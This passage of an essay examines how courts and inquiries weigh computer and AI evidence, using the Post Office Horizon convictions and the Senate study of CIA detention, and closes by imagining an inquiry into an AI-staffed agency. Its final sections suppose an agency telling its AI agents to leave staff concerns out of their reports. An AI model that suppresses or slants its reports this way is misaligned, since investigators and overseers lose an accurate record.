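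Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts would then exclude them unless an exception applied, as they do when one person repeats what another said. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule fits AI poorly, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin answers that the exceptions already separate trustworthy statements from the rest well. His proposal has the advantage of covering AI statements that nobody would call expert opinion, such as the assistant's remark about what Reed wanted. But a routine log might be admitted under the business-records exception without anyone testing the model, so a court would still need something like Rule 707 for the assistant's conclusions.

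### The Post Office Horizon convictions

British courts have trusted a faulty computer system's records over people's accounts. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Independent operators called subpostmasters ran most branches, and their contracts generally made them responsible for missing money. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. Many subpostmasters said the system was wrong, but the Post Office used Horizon's records to prosecute them.

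Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). That is more than 50 a year, up from about eight a year over the previous 11 years (90 in total). The sixfold rise might have suggested a fault in the new system, but each court saw only its own case.

The law had just made such cases easier to bring. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the history. A 1984 statute required anyone who relied on a computer document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. Parliament repealed this test in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless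 there is evidence that it wasn't. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the system worked.

Subpostmasters could see their own terminals but not the error reports at Fujitsu. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, testified in court as an expert in support of the system. A lawyer advising the Post Office wrote in 2013 that Jenkins had failed to disclose faults he knew about. Live testimony therefore does not guarantee the truth, particularly when the witness works for the company that made the system.

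Another insider, Richard Roll, helped expose the problem. He had worked in Fujitsu's support team from 2001 to 2004, and told the BBC in 2015 and the High Court in 2019 that staff there had regularly dealt with software faults and could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had long denied that remote access was possible. After Roll gave his account, a Fujitsu witness had to correct his own evidence about it. The judge also found that a remote change could appear in the records under the subpostmaster's identity.

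The case relied on Fujitsu's internal logs of known errors as well as on Roll. The 555 claimants had the money and lawyers to obtain the logs, and experts on both sides studied them. The logs confirmed that faults had created false shortfalls. They corrected Horizon's bad records, but people who knew the system had to explain that the logs existed and what they meant. Proof that nobody had altered Horizon's data would not have helped Misra if the software had recorded the wrong figures.

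The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. An act of Parliament quashed most of the rest on May 24, 2024. In 2025, the public inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened.

Even so, the presumption about computers remained in place. The ministry called for evidence on it between January and April 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts or AI output, and to exclude evidence that a device captures, such as text messages. Such a reform would probably cover the summary by Reed's assistant but not the instruction Reed typed.

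In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed to abolish the presumption. Under her amendment, courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew it. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, said that the minister seemed determined to deal with the matter through the rules of criminal procedure. He also cited a letter in which the minister wrote that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He observed that the criminal courts in both countries were still functioning.

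There are practical arguments for the presumption. The ministry says computer evidence is common in fraud and sexual offence cases, and in the large number of driving prosecutions. If prosecutors had to prove that every phone and speed camera worked, trials would take much longer. But the presumption relies on defendants being able to find evidence of a fault, and Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that such evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system. In the same debate, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest a computer error without that access.

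Reed would have an even harder time with a classified system. Suppose he insists that he never typed "Use her phone number instead" and that a fault or another user put the words in his session. Under the English presumption, he would need evidence against the system, but its error reports are secret and its only other users in the case were AI agents. An agency that wants to use its log against anyone should have to give the defence's security-cleared expert the system's fault reports, a list of everyone who could write to the log, and a working copy of the model for replay.

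## An inquiry made from documents: the Senate study of CIA detention

The closest real test of an inquiry without witnesses is a Senate investigation of the CIA's secret prisons. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the agency held terrorism suspects in several countries and used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on some of them. These included sleep deprivation for up to 180 hours and waterboarding, in which interrogators poured water into a prisoner's nose and mouth to simulate drowning. In March 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate. Its staff worked from CIA files and did not interview the officers involved. The resulting *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) runs to more than 6,700 pages, of which the public has a summary and findings of about 500.

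Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, wrote in the foreword that a small group of staff went through more than six million pages between early 2009 and late 2012. Ten people working 2,000 hours a year would each have had to read about 80 pages an hour, so the staff must have relied heavily on the search tool that the CIA supplied.

### What officers wrote at the time

Much of the evidence came from cables, the formal messages that officers at the prisons exchanged with headquarters. The officers were telling colleagues what was happening and had no obvious reason to make it sound worse than it was. One internal record describes the waterboarding of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, as a "series of near drownings". The CIA's chief of interrogations called one prison a "dungeon".

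The Senate Intelligence Committee compared such records with what officials later told Congress, the Justice Department and the public. The CIA had said, for example, that it held fewer than 100 people and used the techniques on less than a third of them. The agency had never compiled a complete list, but its files showed at least 119 detainees, at least 39 of whom underwent the techniques. The fraction was right, since 39 is 32.8% of 119, but both totals were too low.

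In January 2009 an officer told the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, that the true number of detainees was at least 112. The officer then emailed himself a note saying that Hayden had told him to keep the number at 98. Hayden has denied hiding anything. The instruction was spoken, and a record of it exists only because the officer chose to write it down.

Officers' private remarks could also contradict official testimony. When the Red Cross reported in 2007 on the treatment of detainees, the CIA's acting general counsel first commented that the report didn't sound far from reality. Hayden told the committee that it contained numerous false allegations.

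The CIA's records were poorest where the abuse was least controlled. More than half of the known detainees passed through a prison that the study calls COBALT. A detainee, Gul Rahman, died there in November 2002 after officers left him half-naked and chained to a concrete floor. The CIA kept almost no detailed records of detentions and interrogations at COBALT that year. At prisons in other countries, its records became less detailed over time. Supervisors sometimes told officers not to put their concerns in writing.

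The Los Angeles Times' *Graphic report on CIA interrogations, torture released by Senate panel* (2014) describes a photograph from the COBALT prison of a well-worn waterboard, with buckets of water and a wet floor. The CIA had said that it never used waterboarding there, and it couldn't explain the picture. The photograph gives good reason to doubt the CIA's account, but it doesn't show who used the board or on whom. A guard could probably have answered both questions quickly, but the inquiry had no one to interview.

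### The destroyed videotapes

The investigation grew out of an earlier one into missing evidence. In 2002 CIA officers videotaped their interrogations of two detainees, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. In November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, who ran the agency's clandestine service, ordered the 92 tapes destroyed. According to Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture*, the White House counsel and the Director of National Intelligence had objected to destroying them.

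Rodriguez later said he wanted to protect the officers who appeared on the tapes. An email from the time contains evidence of another motive. In it, a CIA official reported Rodriguez as saying that any anger over the destruction would be nothing compared with the reaction if the public saw the tapes. As with the note about 98 detainees, investigators have this evidence of intent because one person wrote down what another had said.

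The *New York Times* revealed the destruction of the tapes in December 2007, two years after it happened, citing current and former officials. John Durham, a federal prosecutor, investigated and decided in November 2010 not to bring charges over the tapes. If the CIA had kept the tapes for 25 years, it would have had them until 2027.

In 2007, Hayden offered the committee the cables, arguing that they were an adequate substitute for the tapes. In 2008, staff read thousands of cables about the two men and found that the interrogations had been much harsher than the CIA had told them. This finding led to the full study. The cables were more damaging than the agency seems to have expected.

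But investigators with new questions can no longer check the cables against the tapes. The agency's inspector general did so in 2003, and the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004) reports that 11 tapes were blank and that the recordings were missing a 21-hour period that included two waterboarding sessions. Neither the cables nor the tapes alone would have revealed that gap.

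### A Senate investigation on a CIA network

The CIA insisted that committee staff read its files in a building the agency leased. In June 2009, it built a computer network there called RDINet, with separate drives for the committee's majority, its minority and the agency. CIA employees reviewed each document before putting it on the Senate drives.

Feinstein told the Senate in March 2014 that about 870 documents or pages had disappeared from the committee's side in February 2010, and about 50 in May 2010. By her account, CIA staff first denied removing them, then blamed contractors, and finally said that the White House had given the order, which the White House denied. Her staff found out by noticing that files they had been able to open were gone.

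Leon Panetta, the CIA's director in 2009, had requested summaries of the material going to the Senate, and these caused a worse dispute. The agency considered them internal, but copies reached the committee's drive. Feinstein said that the summaries matched her staff's conclusions on points the CIA later contested. She also said that her staff had moved a printed portion to the committee's own offices because the agency had a history of destroying evidence.

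The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) describes how the agency searched for the summaries. Between January 9 and 12, 2014, two CIA lawyers had three IT employees search the majority's drive, using administrator accounts that the two sides had understood to be for maintenance only. The lawyers also told a monitoring team that the director, John Brennan, had ordered its part of the work. The inspector general found no evidence that Brennan had ordered it or knew of it.

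Brennan halted the search on January 14. The agency's security office then started its own review without waiting for his office to agree, and reconstructed some of the Senate staff's emails. On February 7 the CIA reported the staff to the Justice Department for possibly exploiting a software flaw to get the summaries. The inspector general found no factual basis for the accusation. The flaw did exist, and the search tool did not enforce access limits from 2009 to April 2013. But emptywheel's *How CIA Criminalized a Senate Staffer Google Search* (2015) reproduces an account in which a committee staff member reported the flaw to the CIA in November 2012, after noticing that the tool was indexing the majority's own work.

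Brennan apologised, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute. One reason, according to a Senate aide quoted in PBS's *Senate demands public accounting John Brennan CIA misconduct*, was that the computers were on a CIA network subject to agency monitoring. An accountability board convened by Brennan later decided that the five employees had "acted reasonably", partly because the network had no clear rules, according to The Verge's *CIA cleared illegally searching Senate computers*. Panetta and Feinstein had exchanged letters about access but had no signed agreement, and Senate staff saw a warning at every login that they should expect no privacy.

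In *Minority Views*, the committee's Republicans (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014) blame both sides. They accuse the majority's staff of knowingly removing a privileged document, in breach of the agreed procedures, and of keeping it from the minority for months. They add that neither side's conduct excuses the other's.

The three IT employees were not candid when the inspector general first questioned them, so a log of the searches would have been better evidence of what they did than their answers were. But a log would also have recorded the lawyers' claim that the director had ordered the work, and an investigator would still have had to ask Brennan whether it was true.

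### What the committee could not read or publish

Until September 6, 2006, the CIA restricted information about the programme to the committee's chairman and vice chairman. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody. The minority point out that the law allows such limits for covert action and that the White House controlled them, but they agree that the whole committee should have learned of the programme sooner.

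The later investigation had gaps too. The White House withheld about 9,400 documents while deciding whether to claim *executive privilege*, a president's right to keep certain communications confidential. The committee asked for them in writing three times in 2013 and got no answer. The White House never made a formal claim, so the committee had no decision to challenge. The study may therefore be weakest on what the president and his advisers knew.

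Feinstein chose not to seek declassification of the full study in 2014 because doing so would have delayed the summary. Richard Burr, who had signed the minority's views, became chairman in January 2015 and asked the executive branch to return its copies. In 2016 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the study belonged to Congress, so the Freedom of Information Act did not apply to it. President Obama preserved a copy among his presidential papers, with access closed for 12 years.

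The official process can be slow even for published documents. A request filed in August 2013 for the CIA's response to the study produced a release in April 2025, according to The Black Vault's *CIA Reprocesses Detention Program Record Under FOIA*. The agency had already published a version in 2014.

### The argument over missing interviews

The committee had planned to conduct interviews, but in August 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder expanded Durham's criminal investigation to cover the treatment of detainees. Officers who talked to the Senate might have incriminated themselves, and the CIA would not compel them to appear. The Republicans withdrew from the study, predicting that a review of documents alone would raise more questions than it answered.

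The CIA (2013) made a similar complaint in its official response. It attributed the study's errors to the lack of interviews and to unfamiliarity with how the agency analyses and uses intelligence. It also objected that the study implied deliberate deception, which would have required a conspiracy lasting years and including three directors. This last objection has some force, because a cable can prove that a statement to Congress was false and that somebody at the agency knew better, but rarely that the person who made the statement had read the cable.

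Feinstein and her predecessor as chairman, Jay Rockefeller, replied in the *Washington Post* that the committee had transcripts of more than 100 earlier interviews by the inspector general and other CIA offices. Many were with the people the committee would have called and covered the questions it would have asked. The staff also had cables and emails from the time, which were unaffected by fading memories.

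Chambliss and his colleagues answer that the majority "cannot have it both ways" by complaining that CIA personnel gave the inspector general inaccurate information while treating his interview transcripts as an adequate substitute for new interviews. I think this is partly right. A false answer is still useful evidence of what an official was claiming in 2003, and the cables can show that it was false. But the transcripts don't show how the official would have explained the contradiction, because nobody confronted the official with the cable, as a new interviewer would have.

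The timing also counts against the majority. Holder closed the criminal investigation on August 30, 2012. Feinstein says the study was largely finished by then, but the committee didn't adopt it until December 13, by a vote of 9 to 6, and kept revising the text well into 2014. The committee therefore had time to call at least a few important witnesses.

The committee met CIA staff for about 60 hours in 2013 to discuss the agency's response. According to the committee's minority, the majority's staff spent much of this time explaining their method while analysts who had come to explain particular documents waited outside, and some of the analysts never got to speak. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, the majority passed up a chance to hear from the closest thing it had to witnesses.

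### Testing the claims on particular findings

The CIA had used 20 examples of foiled plots and captured terrorists to justify the techniques. The committee found all 20 wrong in fundamental respects. In its response, the CIA stood by the overall value of the information but conceded faults in nine:

| CIA's own verdict on what it had said | Examples |
|---|---|
| Mischaracterised the effect on a plot, several times | 1 |
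| Imprecise or mistaken in some statements | 4 |
| Imprecise in a single statement | 4 |
| Consistently accurate | 11 |

The serious error was the CIA's claim that the information helped to stop a planned attack on the US consulate in Karachi. The information had only revealed plotting, which led the consulate to improve its protection. So reading documents was enough to make the CIA correct itself in nearly half of the cases. The other 11 remain in dispute, although both sides had the same files.

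Some of that dispute is about what counts as an enhanced technique. In April 2002 Abu Zubaydah told FBI agents about Jose Padilla, an American whom al-Qaeda had sent to carry out an attack. The committee credited this to ordinary questioning, because the Justice Department didn't approve the enhanced techniques until August. The minority replied that interrogators had kept him awake for 126.5 of the previous 136 hours, and that sleep deprivation later became an approved technique. An interview might have supplied an officer's opinion of whether exhaustion made him talk, but it would not have settled whether sleep deprivation counts as an enhanced technique before anyone had called it one.

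Another disagreement can be settled by reading the source more closely. The study says CIA lawyers stated in 2001 that "a novel application of the necessity defense" could protect officials who tortured someone to save lives. The CIA objects that the draft memo used "novel" as a warning, since no American court had accepted the argument. That correction is fair, but the same sentence of the memo goes on to suggest that the CIA could make the argument if it followed Israel's example, so the agency's version is also incomplete.

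Interviews would have helped most in establishing what President Bush knew. According to CIA records, no officer briefed him on the specific techniques before April 2006. By then, the agency had used them on 38 of the 39 detainees. Bush wrote in his memoir that he discussed the techniques with the CIA's director, George Tenet, in 2002 and approved them. John Rizzo, a senior CIA lawyer at the time, wrote in his own memoir that he didn't believe Bush knew of them in 2002 or 2003. The CIA admits that its records on the subject are incomplete.

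The committee carefully worded its finding as a statement about the records, but a reader could take it to mean that Bush did not know. The lack of a note is weak evidence that two people never had a conversation. Tenet was the obvious person to ask. He might have forgotten or protected his former boss, but investigators could have asked him who else was in the room.

### The same inquiry in an AI-staffed agency

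An AI-staffed agency could have given the committee a far better record of its paperwork. Software that logs every session would have documented the office work of COBALT's first few months, of which the CIA kept almost no record, and it could have maintained the list of detainees that the CIA never compiled. But it would not have captured what guards did in a corridor unless a camera or another person recorded it.

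Investigators could also have used replay to test where the claims of success came from. In 2004 a CIA lawyer asked staff for examples in which the techniques had directly saved lives. The lawyer insisted on "iron clad" cases with citations to cables, but asked only for successes. No one can rerun the human staff's work under the same conditions, but if an AI agent had drafted the list, an investigator could give the same agent the same cables and ask for failures as well. If the agent then gave a different account of the Karachi claim, the wording of the request would be a likely cause of the difference.

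The amount of text would be much harder to handle. In the earlier illustration, 10,000 agents each produced about 330,000 words an hour. At 300 words a page, they would fill six million pages in about 33 minutes. Senate staff with a search tool could not keep up, so they would need their own AI reviewers, running on their own machines.

Investigators of an AI-staffed agency would also have far fewer earlier interviews to draw on. The CIA inspector general's 2004 review used more than 100 interviews. If AI agents had done nine tenths of the work, perhaps ten people would have been worth questioning, most of them the officials who gave the orders. The committee majority's main answer to its critics would then have been much weaker.

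The study's most damaging evidence came from people who were uncomfortable with what they saw. Medical officers warned that the techniques could worsen injuries, interrogators objected to using them on cooperating detainees, and an officer made a note of what Hayden had said. Supervisors who wanted less of this in writing had to persuade their staff one at a time, and some staff wrote it down anyway. An agency could add one line to its AI agents' standing instructions telling them all to leave concerns out of their reports. If the log included the instructions, that line would be strong evidence against whoever wrote it, but the concerns might never exist in a form investigators could recover.

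Detainees could still speak for themselves, as they did to the Red Cross. Anna Brandt, who doesn't know about Reed's search, could not.
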